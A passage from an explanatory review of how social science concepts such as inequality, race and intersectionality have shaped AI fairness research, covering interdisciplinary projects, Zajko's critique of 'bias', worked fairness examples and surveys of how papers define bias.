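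By the end, the Leiden team had moved from describing AI ethics to looking for ways to provoke conversations within it. Because its purpose changed, the project fits the definition of critical interdisciplinarity, although it did not change any AI system. The team knew that its problem had changed and could say why. Ordinary AI projects also change purpose, but often without anyone noticing. Moats and colleagues give the example of a project to improve access to government services that turns into one to maximise clicks on a government web page.

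Moats and colleagues trace each of the four changes to a moment of tension, as Maniglier's idea would predict. This is weak evidence for the idea, because they started with the changes and looked back for their causes. They did not list the tensions that produced no change, so the project can't show how often tension leads to change. The changes may also have had other causes. Moats had been staging encounters between disciplines since 2017 and might have steered the project in that direction even without any arguments.

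It is also unclear how much the disciplines mattered. The disagreements did not follow the usual line between technical and interpretive fields, and people with similar approaches sometimes took different sides. Someone from any field might have helped by asking what "works" means. But people who share a field are less likely to ask, because they tend to assume they already know.

### Building a misinformation detector

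The Leiden team studied AI ethics from outside, but at the University of Bristol two social scientists worked with two data scientists who were building an AI system to detect misinformation. *‘We have opened a can of worms’* (Domínguez Hernández and Owen, 2024) describes how the social scientists ran the collaboration. All four describe the system in a companion paper, *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2022).

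The group used collaborative ethnography, in which the people under study help interpret and write about their own work. It met regularly for about eight months. The data scientists explained what they were doing, drew diagrams with the social scientists, and corrected and expanded their drafts.

The data scientists had collected about 13,000 claims from 115 fact-checking organisations, and more than 20 million related Twitter posts in 41 languages. They wanted to label every claim either "factual" or "misinformation", but fact-checkers use many other verdicts and don't always agree. So they left out inconclusive verdicts, kept a claim only if the fact-checkers were unanimous, and counted "half true" as misinformation.

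About 95% of the claims were misinformation, because fact-checkers spend most of their time on falsehoods. A model that rejected every claim would therefore be 95% accurate and no use to anyone. To avoid being misled, the data scientists reported a different measure, the F₁ score, for each category. If P is the share of claims the model puts in a category that really belong there, and R is the share of that category's claims that it finds, then

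F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that rejected everything would find none of the factual claims and so score zero for that category. The data scientists also tested the model on events absent from its training data, which made the test harder but more realistic. They knew of many technical weaknesses in their work.

The social scientists asked whether fact-checkers' verdicts should count as truth. For most of 2020, Western media widely dismissed the claim that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory. Fact-checkers changed their position in 2021, when calls to investigate the claim grew. A model trained on the earlier verdicts could keep flagging articles that fact-checkers would no longer call false. The group also discussed how social media companies profit from attention, including attention to misinformation. A detector might help these companies look responsible while they carry on as before.

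The data scientists accepted that these were real problems but considered them outside the scope of their project. They expected larger and better-balanced datasets to offset the tool's limitations, while the social scientists thought more data would not be enough. One group member said they had opened a can of worms and asked what they were going to do about it.

The collaborators agreed that anyone who publishes such a model should also publish a report on its limits, including those that come from the developers' own values and institutional commitments. The project made its data-collection code public so that other people could examine every decision behind the dataset. But it had its own deadlines, and its first technical publications came out before the collaboration's findings and didn't mention them. The two accounts describe new recommendations and a better understanding of the detector's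 limits, but no change to the detector itself.

This was partly due to timing. In Leiden, people argued about the question before they had settled how to answer it. The Bristol social scientists arrived after the technical project had received its funding and set its goals, and their study ran alongside it. They had invited the data scientists to join a study of the detector, but this gave the social scientists no say in the detector's purpose.

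The Bristol project also reversed the usual service relationship. The social scientists designed the study and led the writing, while the data scientists advised them on technical matters. This kind of critical work could also subordinate the data scientists. Domínguez Hernández and Owen recognised that they could end up speaking for their colleagues or drawing them into a critique they did not share, so they gave those colleagues time to object to drafts.

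### When friction helps, and who pays for it

No one has compared teams that worked through their disagreements with similar teams that avoided them. Most of these accounts also come from team members, and a team that fell out badly is less likely to write a paper together. Disagreements that ended well are therefore probably easier to find in print than those that ended badly.

The accounts still suggest when an argument is worth having. It helps if someone can act on the result, as the Leiden team could when it changed its search. Moats and colleagues add that collaborators need enough in common to hold a conversation and enough differences to surprise one another. Time also matters. The same kind of map prompted long reflection within the Leiden team but mostly complaints in the focus groups, whose members had just met and had less at stake.

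When these conditions are missing, friction may hurt a project without improving it. Even in the wheelchair project, where discussion was essential, a couple of team members resented time spent "just talking" when they wanted to write code. Wheelchair users had to wait as well. But when a team skips the discussion, people outside it may suffer instead. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point out that platforms tend to dismiss a small number of errors as negligible. The people whose posts a detector wrongly removes then have to appeal.

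Moats and colleagues think teams should provoke disagreements, but with care. They draw on feminist writing about care, which considers the unnoticed work of maintaining relationships and how unequally conflict can affect people. A professor can usually ask an awkward question without risk, but a junior researcher who needs that professor's support might keep quiet, or speak up and suffer for it. The Leiden team invited everyone to every discussion, and its members felt able to question one another because they had come to trust each other.

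These issues will affect more people as joint projects multiply. Carrigan and Wylie (2023) describe collaboration between STS scholars and scientists or engineers as a growing trend, in part because researchers on both sides want to reform science and technology. Domínguez Hernández and Owen describe two ways in which social scientists fear they will fail at such reform. They may become too accommodating to criticise anything, or they may take the moral high ground and treat their colleagues with suspicion. Domínguez Hernández and Owen propose that critics share responsibility for what happens next. A critic who only lists a detector's faults gives the data scientists more work without helping them do it.

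People may use care as a reason to avoid hard questions, especially if critics have to do most of the caring. In the PULSE dispute, Gebru had reason to feel that others should be the patient ones. Moats and colleagues reply that care and provocation need not conflict, since arguing among themselves showed them how much they had in common.

That reply is convincing for a group of academics who had no deadline and little to lose. It is less convincing for a company, where an ethnographer who argues against a product may be threatening her colleagues' jobs as well as her own. Her colleagues could listen carefully and still have good reason to hope she was wrong.

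## Can theories of inequality replace the idea of bias?

Collaborators who disagree about what "bias" means usually keep using the word. In 2020 the sociologist Zajko argued that they should often drop it and instead name the inequality that worries them and what they want in its place. If AI researchers accepted this, they would be using social theory to change one of their central concepts as well as to apply it.

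### Zajko's argument, step by step

1. People who write about AI use "bias" for almost any pattern they consider a problem. They name many varieties, but in each of them a biased result is either inaccurate or undesirable.
2. Better data and models can make a result more accurate, but an accurate result can still be unjust. If mostly men do a certain job, an image search that returns mostly pictures of men is accurate, and it reinforces the idea that the job is for men.
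3. Calling a result undesirable does not specify what would be desirable. Researchers can adopt a fairness criterion to fill the gap, but the criteria contradict one another.
4. Talk of bias concentrates on groups that are worse off and neglects the arrangements that make other groups better off.
5. Social theorists already have specific concepts for these arrangements, and explanations of how people keep them going.
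6. Researchers should therefore name the arrangements they want to avoid reproducing, and the kind of society they would prefer.

Other sociologists have made a similar case. In *Toward a Sociology of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Joyce, Smith-Doerr and colleagues (2021) call for research on inequality and structural change.

Few researchers would deny that accurate data can record injustice. Whether the word "bias" makes that injustice harder to address is less certain, because it depends on how people think when they use the word. On this point, Zajko relies on Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who studies the ethics of information technology.

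### Hoffmann's comparison with discrimination law

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that research on fair algorithms has the same weaknesses as US antidiscrimination law, including the search for a culprit. The legal scholar Alan Freeman wrote in 1978 that American courts had come to treat discrimination as the misconduct of particular people. Victims had to trace their treatment to a blameworthy person, even if winning the case wouldn't help them unless many other things also changed. Hoffmann argues that researchers do something similar when they look for a biased designer, dataset or line of code, and so leave out any injustice they can't trace to a specific fault.

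The law also tends to consider one kind of disadvantage at a time. Kimberlé Crenshaw, another legal scholar, found that Black women lost employment cases partly because courts compared them with Black men in claims about race and with white women in claims about sex. Computer scientists have since devised ways to check fairness across very large numbers of subgroups. Hoffmann welcomes this but thinks it misses Crenshaw's point, which was about how institutions create and rank the groups.

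Lawyers and computer scientists both concentrate on rights, opportunities and money. Safiya Noble showed that Google searches for "black girls" had returned degrading results. A company can repay lost money, but Hoffmann doubts that an apology or a small change to the software makes up for such an attack on someone's dignity. Even equal error rates can have unequal effects, because people with money and free time can more easily contest a wrong decision.

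Hoffmann's comparison makes it plausible that a narrow idea of discrimination leads people to narrow remedies, but it doesn't show that the word "bias" is responsible. Computer scientists might concentrate on data and code whatever the problem was called, because they know how to change them. Hoffmann also accepts that work on rights and opportunities can help oppressed people, and describes the weaknesses as a place to start rather than a reason to give up.

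### What "conservative" and "radical" mean here

Zajko calls an approach to AI conservative if it preserves the existing social, political and economic order, and radical if it would fundamentally change that order. He is not referring to political parties, and notes that self-described conservatives sometimes want sweeping change. He doesn't think preserving things is always bad, but he objects that AI developers do it by default and so never consider the alternatives. He compares this to the economic concept of opportunity cost, the value of the option someone gave up.

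He wrote during the protests that followed after Minneapolis police officers killed George Floyd in 2020. A conservative project, in his sense, would give the police more accurate predictions, while people working on a radical one would ask whether public safety has to depend so heavily on the police, and what could replace them.

Zajko uses Green and Viljoen's *Algorithmic Realism* (2020) to explain how developers who try to be neutral end up being conservative. Green and Viljoen call the usual way of thinking in computer science "formalism", in which computer scientists regard their methods as objective, judge an algorithm by mathematical properties such as accuracy and speed, and assume that algorithms can help with any problem.

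Papers on predicting reoffending show the effect of the second habit. Green and Viljoen quote one that calls the rate of reoffending a "constraint" over which the researchers have no direct control. A judge deciding a case today can reasonably treat the rate as fixed, but governments can change it over several years, for example through housing or drug treatment. Researchers who always treat it as fixed will only look for better ways to sort defendants.

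The same habit can also produce bad predictions. Traffic engineers have long used models in which wider roads reduce congestion. But people drove more once the wider roads opened, and much of the expected benefit disappeared. Planners would want to avoid that mistake even if they had no interest in social justice.

Green and Viljoen think that fairness criteria usually extend formalism, because researchers add a new requirement to the model and leave everything around it unchanged. As a remedy, they propose "algorithmic realism", named after legal realism, a movement in American law. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on working hours because it interfered with workers' freedom to make contracts. Critics objected that the judges had reasoned from a general principle and ignored actual working conditions. The legal realists who followed judged laws by their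 effects, but they did not abolish formal legal reasoning. Green and Viljoen likewise want to keep formal methods in computer science and add to them.

Zajko's two terms are useful for asking what a project leaves unchanged, but they do not distinguish between projects that leave the same things unchanged. By his definition, a reform that spares thousands of people a wrongful police stop is as conservative as one that only makes arrests quicker, if both leave the police in the same position. A team choosing between these reforms would need another criterion.

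### Class, gender and settler colonialism

Zajko gives three examples of what researchers could discuss instead of bias. The first is class. People can speak of bias when a lender refuses someone because of a mistake in a credit report. The word fits less well when a lender deliberately finds poor people and sells them ruinous loans, a practice usually called predatory. If bias were the only problem, a lender could solve it by preying on everybody equally. Zajko would rather ask what keeps poor people poor, and whether an automated decision should be part of the process at all. A radical approach would also try to reduce differences in wealth.

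Zajko questions the categories used for gender. Some software classifies people in photographs as male or female. Researchers can make it equally accurate for both, but they still assume that everyone belongs to one of two groups and that appearance reveals which. Doctors cannot always classify a body this way, and surgeons have done irreversible harm by operating on people to make their bodies fit. Zajko calls the underlying structure heteropatriarchy, a social order in which men rank above women and people are assumed to be heterosexual and not transgender. Someone who wanted to change it might design systems without assuming two genders. Equality between men and women can also be superficial. An equal chance of a paid job makes little difference to a woman who is still expected to do most of the unpaid work at home.

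Zajko's last example concerns race and colonialism in Canada. Indigenous people there have often had worse schools, health care and basic services than other Canadians, and their children are much more likely to grow up poor or in foster care. An unprejudiced hiring algorithm would help with only a small part of this. Zajko attributes the rest to settler colonialism, in which newcomers take control of the land and try to eliminate the societies already living on it. He argues that even equality is not a sufficient goal here, because treating Indigenous people exactly like other citizens could amount to assimilating them, when many want their land and the right to govern themselves. Sociologists continue to develop this argument, as in *Robots Behaving Badly* (2026), which examines AI from an anti-colonial and Indigenous perspective.

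The examples support Zajko's claim that "reducing bias" is too vague a goal. Redistributing wealth, abandoning a system of classification and returning land are very different actions, and a team that promised to reduce societal bias could mean any of them or none. But Zajko does not describe a system that somebody built differently because of a theory of inequality, and recommends Sasha Costanza-Chock's guide to "design justice" for practical advice.

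### An invented example: two groups of applicants

Zajko's objection to equal opportunity is easier to see with numbers. As a fairness criterion, equal opportunity requires qualified people in both groups to have the same probability of selection:

P(selected | qualified, group A) = P(selected | qualified, group B)

The vertical bar means "given that the person is". Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications from each group, and 400 applicants in group A and 200 in group B are qualified. A model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the rest in both groups. The last column shows what would happen if better schooling raised the number of qualified applicants in group B to 300.

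| | Group A | Group B | Group B with better schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Qualified and selected | 320 | 160 | 240 |
| Unqualified and selected | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Share of applicants selected | 38% | 24% | 31% |

The model meets the criterion because a qualified person has an 80% chance of being selected in either group. It meets a stricter version, described by Hoffmann, that also compares false positives. But it selects 38% of group A and 24% of group B.

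A statistician can say exactly where this gap comes from. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, the model selects

0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.7q

of that group. Only q differs, so a gap of 20 percentage points in qualifications becomes a gap of 14 points in selection. Retraining the model cannot close it unless the model starts to treat equally qualified people differently. The statistician would also check the label. If "qualified" came from managers who underrated people in group B, more than 200 of them might be able to do the job, and the model would only appear to meet the criterion.

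A sociologist would want to know why q differs. The formula doesn't explain the difference, and it would be the same if A and B were swapped. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), a paper on AI in education, quotes a similar complaint by Hanna and colleagues, who write that criteria of this kind "deny the hierarchical nature" of racial groups. Perhaps group B's schools have fewer teachers because of decades of segregation. If so, improving those schools would close half the gap with no change to the model. The sociologist might also ask who decided what "qualified" means, and whether the job needs a degree.

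### Equal opportunity and substantive equality

Equality of opportunity is also a political ideal, older and broader than the formula. Its supporters accept unequal rewards as long as people have an equal chance to earn them, and consider it unfair to penalise anyone for circumstances beyond their control. Zajko objects that nobody chooses their first school, and early advantages lead to later ones. There is no age at which these influences stop mattering and a person becomes wholly responsible for their own qualifications. An employer's model can't separate effort from circumstance either. He cites the economist John Roemer, who thinks each society has to decide through politics what people are responsible for.

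Substantive equality goes further by requiring a society to change the conditions that disadvantage some groups, which in the example would mean improving group B's schools. This involves redistribution, as Zajko acknowledges, and can take resources from people who benefit from the present arrangement.

Selecting both groups at the same rate would be a different policy. To reach 38% in group B, the employer would have to select another 140 people, at least 100 of them unqualified, because only 40 qualified people remain. If none of those 40 were selected, an unqualified applicant would have a 27.5% chance of selection in group B and a 10% chance in group A. If all 40 were selected, every qualified person in group B would get in, compared with 80% in group A, and equal opportunity would no longer hold. The employer could instead cut group A's selection rate to 24%, but at least 80 qualified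 people would lose their places.

Whether equal rates are worth imposing depends on what the applicants are applying for. On a training course, unqualified people can learn what their schools failed to teach them, so equal rates might be a good way to reach substantive equality. In a job that is dangerous without the right skills, equal rates would put some people in work they cannot safely do, without improving the schools. The law may matter too. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, distinguishes between removing features of an algorithm that create unfair obstacles and affirmative action, which has to meet stringent requirements in the United States. An employer who fixes a faulty label is removing an unfair obstacle, while one who imposes equal rates on a sound model is probably closer to affirmative action.

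*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) urges practitioners not to treat satisfying a criterion as proof of justice. The example of the applicants shows why, and it also shows that unequal selection rates don't prove a model is faulty. A campaigner who blamed this model for the 14-point gap would be pushing the employer to spend money on software when group B needed teachers.

### Philosophers on structural injustice

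Philosophers have developed ideas that can connect the two kinds of question. Iris Marion Young held that structural injustice exists when social processes systematically expose large groups to domination, or deprive them of the means to develop and use their abilities. Atoosa Kasirzadeh applied this account to AI and concluded that algorithmic fairness "does not accommodate structural injustices in its current scope". Deborah Hellman thinks it is wrong to compound an injustice, which someone may do by relying on evidence that an earlier injustice produced. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a gap in a model's performance between two groups matters more when the worse-served group already suffers greater injustice.

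Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, think these accounts still miss something. They compare two algorithms for deciding where to send police patrols. One predicts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to find suspects after someone reports a violent crime. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where residents then face more mistaken stops and arrests, but the predictive system seems less fair.

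Loi and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that records of past crime depend more on injustice than camera footage does. They ask whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. A camera would still show who committed a crime, but past crime would often be a poor guide to future crime, because crime would be more evenly spread without segregation and neglect. Some places would be exceptions, such as a busy station, where pickpockets would gather in any society. When evidence fails this test, Loi and colleagues think people should be more cautious about using it to punish.

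The test distinguishes cases that the earlier formula treats alike. One employer might select applicants by a test of the skills the job requires, while another reaches the same percentages by relying partly on home addresses. If schools were equally good everywhere, the skills test would still identify qualified people, but addresses would be of little use to the employer. A rejected applicant would have more reason to resent being judged by their address than by their skills. Loi and colleagues' principle would need extending to cover this case, though, because turning down an application is not exactly a punishment.

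The test also requires a view of what a just society would be like, and people will disagree about what crime or schooling would look like there. It therefore depends on theories of inequality but does not settle which is true.

### Objections to the structural approach

Social scientists often measure a construct through its observable effects, which helps answer developers who may complain that they can count wrongful rejections but not settler colonialism. Researchers can compare the schools open to Indigenous children with those open to others without having a single number for settler colonialism. They can also model how a decision affects people later. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) presents a model with adjustable settings for the size of these later effects, so that users can explore changes outside the algorithm. In the hiring example, one such change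 might be free training for every rejected applicant, which would make rejection less harmful. Someone would still have to estimate the settings from evidence. Some of Zajko's concepts are also harder to test than others. A team could find out whether school funding explains the gap in qualifications, but before it blamed heteropatriarchy for a gap between men and women, it would have to say what evidence would count against that explanation.

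Theories of inequality also conflict. Zajko acknowledges that Marxists, critical race theorists and other scholars of racism disagree about how much class matters and what "white supremacy" means. He replies that they all explain racism by social structure rather than by individual prejudice alone. That shared view justifies looking beyond the prejudices of whoever built the model, but it isn't enough to choose a remedy. If group B has fewer qualified applicants because more of its families are poor, a government might give extra money to every school with poor pupils. If schools treat group B's children worse whatever their parents earn, that money would leave part of the problem unsolved. A team can sometimes find out which theory fits by comparing poor children from both groups. Computer scientists have conflicting fairness criteria too, so they can't reasonably demand that theorists of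 inequality agree completely before using their work.

Others will object that Zajko is bringing his politics into technical work. He openly makes a moral argument, and goals such as decolonisation are controversial. Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, answers data scientists who say that taking political stances isn't their job. He argues that trying to stay out of politics helps preserve the status quo and is therefore a political stance too. He expects data scientists to recognise and debate their political visions, but not to share a single one.

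Green's answer rebuts the claim that existing practice is neutral, but it gives no reason to prefer Zajko's politics to anyone else's. A reader could accept that accurate data may record injustice and still think that equal treatment is the right goal, or that the government should not redistribute wealth. A development team also has no mandate to settle such matters for a public agency. Zajko's approach does have one advantage over talk of bias. If a team announces that it wants to redistribute wealth, voters and officials can tell it not to. They may not notice the same choice when it is presented as making a system less biased.

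A more practical objection is that developers cannot change society. Green and Viljoen largely agree. They describe computer scientists as one group among many, and expect realism to do little about algorithms used by authoritarian governments or exploitative companies. But developers still choose what to work on, and Zajko counts refusing to build something as a way to withdraw support from an unjust structure. Refusing is hard for a junior employee, and may only pass the work to someone else. In the applicant example, a developer could take the less drastic step of telling the employer that the gap comes from unequal qualifications, so that nobody presents a new model as the solution. *Algorithmic Realism* (Green, 2026), a book that shares its title with the earlier paper, offers data scientists a step-by-step guide to using their skills for social justice.

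### Is "bias" insufficient, or should people drop it?

These claims need different evidence. Zajko only has to find injustice that would remain without any errors to show that the idea of bias is insufficient. To show that people should drop the word, he also has to show that other concepts can serve the same purpose, or that using the word does more harm than good.

His later research on welfare gives good evidence for the first claim. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) draws most of its recent examples from the Netherlands. In the mid-2000s, Dutch officials looked for fraud by comparing a household's water use with the number of people who said they lived there. Even if this method had never made a mistake, officials would still have been examining the private lives of people on benefits in a way that other citizens would not tolerate, and punishing some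 who had misunderstood the rules or could not afford to follow them. Zajko concludes that making algorithms fairer will do little about marginalisation, and that the decision to use them on poor neighbourhoods matters as much as how they work.

The same article shows why people still need to look for errors. In the Dutch region of Walcheren, an audit found that a fraud algorithm's warnings were "largely randomly determined". Rotterdam used a model with 315 variables from 2017 to 2021 and suspended it after an external audit. Journalists later called the model alarmingly inaccurate. Zajko also discusses the SyRI system for detecting welfare fraud, but he conflates it with the separate scandal in which authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, so his account is not a reliable guide to what either system did.

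A theory of inequality could have led an auditor to suspect these systems, but it could not have shown that their scores were close to random, or how far the US health-care algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs.

Zajko's wording allows for this, since he writes that researchers should "often" abandon the concept of bias where they have a more specific account of inequality. He also thinks social scientists can help to improve accuracy. His case is therefore strongest against "societal bias", which names neither an error nor a cause. Someone who uses that phrase about the job applicants could usually say instead that group B's schools have too few teachers, if they mean that and have evidence for it.

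"Bias" is a vague word, but it may be the honest one when the cause of a disparity is unknown. A journalist who finds that an algorithm rejects twice as many people from one group has good reason to report the difference before anyone can explain it. Engineers, judges and newspaper readers also already recognise the word, so an accusation of bias can bring them into an argument that a paper on settler colonialism would not. The risk Zajko and Hoffmann identify comes afterwards, if a company equalises the error rates, announces that the bias has gone, and everyone stops asking why the groups were unequal.

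## Have technical definitions of bias changed?

AI researchers still use the word "bias", which Zajko thought they should often drop, but they may have changed what they mean by it. Since 2020, several teams have checked this by reading large numbers of papers and recording how researchers define bias, which groups they compare and what they measure.

### What would count as change

A social concept can change technical work at four levels:

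- the words, when papers on bias begin to mention racism or power
- the definition, when researchers count something as bias that they did not count before, or stop counting something they did
- the measurement, when they collect different data or calculate something different, so that a system that used to pass a test may now fail
- the decision, when someone alters, restricts or abandons a system as a result

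A change at one level need not lead to a change at another. The researchers who found a better label for the US health-care algorithm changed the measurement without needing a new definition of bias. A company could also announce a broad definition and keep running the same tests.

A new measurement can also leave out most of the concept that inspired it if researchers keep only the part that fits a calculation they already know how to do. One way to check for this is to ask what a sociologist could still object to after a system has passed the test.

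### Bias in language technology

In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues collected every paper they could find on social bias in systems that process written language, such as translation programs and hate-speech detectors. For each of the 146 papers, they recorded why the researchers thought bias mattered and what the proposed technique measured or tried to reduce. They then sorted these reasons and techniques by type of harm. Allocational harms are unfair distributions of resources or opportunities, such as loans and jobs. Representational harms occur when a system stereotypes or demeans a group, or fails to recognise that it exists.

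| Type of harm | Papers that gave it as a motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable links between a system's behaviour and a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

A paper can appear in more than one row, and the table omits 20 surveys and frameworks. The widest gap is in the row for allocational harms. Some researchers measured stereotypes in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system, and speculated that these would later affect how employers filter CVs. A lower stereotype score in these studies is not evidence that anyone has a better chance of a job. The researchers may have had no access to an employer's software to test this.

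The papers also used one term for different problems. "Racial bias" could mean that a system associated African American names with unpleasant words, or that it rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive than others. If a developer removed the association with names, the system could still penalise people for the way they write. About a third of the papers gave no apparent moral reason for studying bias. Some of these treated it as a performance flaw, for example because a translation program made more mistakes in sentences about women.

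Work on stereotypes drew more on other disciplines. One team adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to study people's unconscious associations, to measure associations in word embeddings. Sap and colleagues, whose work the survey singles out, found that people labelling tweets were significantly less likely to label African-American English as offensive when told about possible differences of dialect. Hate-speech detectors learn from such labels, so knowledge of dialect changed the measurement without any new formula.

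Blodgett and colleagues asked other researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, to whom and why, and to work with the affected communities. Their survey mostly shows that social concerns changed how papers were worded before they changed how bias was measured. They compared each paper with its own stated aims, so even a researcher with no interest in social theory has reason to take the mismatch between aims and measurements seriously.

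### Race as a measurement problem

Most fairness criteria compare groups, so someone first has to sort people into them. Statistical parity in pretrial detention, for example, requires

P(detained | R = a) = P(detained | R = b)

where R is a defendant's recorded race. Researchers have argued a great deal about such formulas and much less about R.

In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) point out that even in the dispute over COMPAS, it was unclear how defendants had been assigned a race. A ProPublica journalist told them he did not know how the county had done it. The county's records treated "Hispanic" as a race, while the US census treats it as an ethnicity.

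Hanna and colleagues, who worked at Google, used sociology and critical race theory to argue that race is not a fixed attribute of a person. People created racial categories for purposes that included slavery and colonial rule, and institutions still act on those categories. Race also has several dimensions, and different dimensions suit different kinds of study.

| Dimension | How researchers can measure it | What it may help them study |
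|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Ask an open question | Voting and political mobilisation |
| Self-classification | Offer boxes to tick on a form | Population change and rates of disease |
| Observed race | Have an interviewer classify the person | Discrimination and segregation |
| Reflected race | Ask "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Physical appearance | Record skin colour, hair and features | Discrimination |

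Suppose a man calls himself Latino, ticks "white" on a form with no better option, and looks Black to a police officer. A study of unfair police stops needs to record how the officer saw him. If the researchers use the form instead, they will count him as white and may find less discrimination than there is. A different idea of race can change the result of a fairness test even if the formula stays the same.

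Hanna and colleagues also wanted researchers to look beyond the formula and study racism as well as race. They cite work by Rashida Richardson and colleagues on predictive policing in 13 US jurisdictions, nine of which had systems that used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. A city could reject a system on that evidence without comparing its error rates by race.

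In *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes argued that a system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, but one that uses racial categories relies on categories that are themselves unequal. They suggested replacing these categories with groups that an algorithm finds in patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues replied that a measure based on segregation might not suit studies of criminal justice, education or employment. They also expected people to interpret the groups as races anyway.

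In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined 60 papers from the field's main conference between 2018 and 2020 that discussed race. Of these, 36 treated race formally, but 12 of the 36 left the categories for someone else to define. The other 24 used 14 different sets of categories. The most common set, used in 11 papers, divided people into Black and white.

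Abdu and colleagues accept that different studies may need different categories, but 15 of the 24 papers gave no reason for their choice. The reasons given were sometimes technical. Some algorithms could handle only two groups. One team had no data on sensitive traits, so it used the first yes-or-no column in its dataset instead. Only three of the 24 papers explained what they did with multiracial people. One gave them their own category, another put them under "other", and the third left them out.

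In many of these papers, researchers seem to have adapted the idea of race to fit the algorithm more than they used sociology to shape the algorithm. But Abdu and colleagues cannot show whether researchers later took Hanna and colleagues' advice, because the sample ends with the 2020 conference, where Hanna and colleagues presented it.

Research on face analysis had already begun to change in 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru grouped faces by skin type instead of race, partly because camera settings favour lighter skin. The measure suited the system they were testing, though Hanna and colleagues warn against treating skin colour as equivalent to race. *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) introduces a form on which developers can record how they chose racial categories and assigned people to them. This would let others question the choice, but it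 would not stop developers from choosing two groups for convenience.

### Intersectionality and subgroups

Kimberlé Crenshaw, a legal scholar who studied Black women's employment cases, coined "intersectionality" for the way forms of oppression combine. In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) examined how 30 papers on AI fairness used this idea. Most of the team had trained as computer scientists. They took six themes from the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge and wrote three or four questions about each, such as whether a paper mentioned power.

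A paper had to answer only one question to count as engaging with a theme. By that standard, 97% of papers engaged with complexity, which computer scientists often took to mean testing many groups, but only 53% engaged with power. 60% considered relationships, such as those between researchers' decisions and the people they affect, but only 7% did when the team required answers to three questions. None of the 11 engineering papers discussed power, inequality, social context or these relationships.

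Researchers usually turned intersectionality into a check on subgroups. One paper created a variable by combining each person's ethnicity and marital status. Such checks can find problems that simpler ones miss. The table illustrates this with invented numbers of qualified applicants whom an employer's model wrongly rejects.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |
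| White | 40 of 400 (10%) | 320 of 1,600 (20%) | 360 of 2,000 (18%) |
| Total | 90 of 500 (18%) | 360 of 2,000 (18%) | 450 of 2,500 (18%) |

The model rejects 18% of each racial group and 18% of each sex, so it passes separate checks on race and sex. But it rejects half of the Black women, and this shows up only when race and sex are checked together.

The employer would still have to decide which combinations to check. According to one paper in the review, there are usually 10 to 20 legally protected attributes. Even 10 yes-or-no attributes produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so this employer would have fewer than three applicants per subgroup on average. Knowing which groups employers have mistreated in the past would help narrow the list.

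In most of these papers, researchers reduced intersectionality to fit a technical method. They kept the point that categories combine but dropped much of the analysis of institutions, the omission Hoffmann had criticised. Of the papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality, 64% discussed power, compared with 25% of the others. But only eight papers did not cite this scholarship, and researchers who already cared about power may have been more likely to read it.

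### A broader official definition

Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) wrote a broader definition of bias for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards institute, in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (SP 1270). They conclude that the statistical definition does not cover the full range of risks.

Digital Watch's *Socio-technical approach is needed to mitigate bias in AI, NIST report argues* describes two kinds of bias in addition to the statistical kind. Systemic bias results from institutions that operate in ways that disadvantage certain social groups. Human bias can arise when people use data to fill gaps in what they know, for example by letting someone's neighbourhood affect how suspicious they are of that person.

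The NIST publication changed the definition of bias, since an auditor could now call even an accurate model of arrests biased because of how the police operate. But it added the social concept without changing the statistical one. An organisation could still run its usual tests for statistical bias and write only a paragraph about the other two kinds. NIST describes the publication as a first step on its *AI Research* page.

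SP 1270 was still in place in May 2026, when NIST's website listed it with no notice of withdrawal on a page last updated in March 2023. The White House has told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from a different document, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which NIST is revising. But official definitions can disappear quickly. The journalist Alyson Klein reported in December 2026 that the US Education Department had withdrawn its own guidance on AI bias in schools (*Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*, 2026).

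### How recent papers define bias

Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in language models and other AI systems, covering about ten years at four leading research venues. Of these papers, 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias. Sixty-one of those gave examples instead, such as a translation program that assumes a doctor is a man. The others relied on a formula, such as the difference between the numbers of men and women in a set of images.

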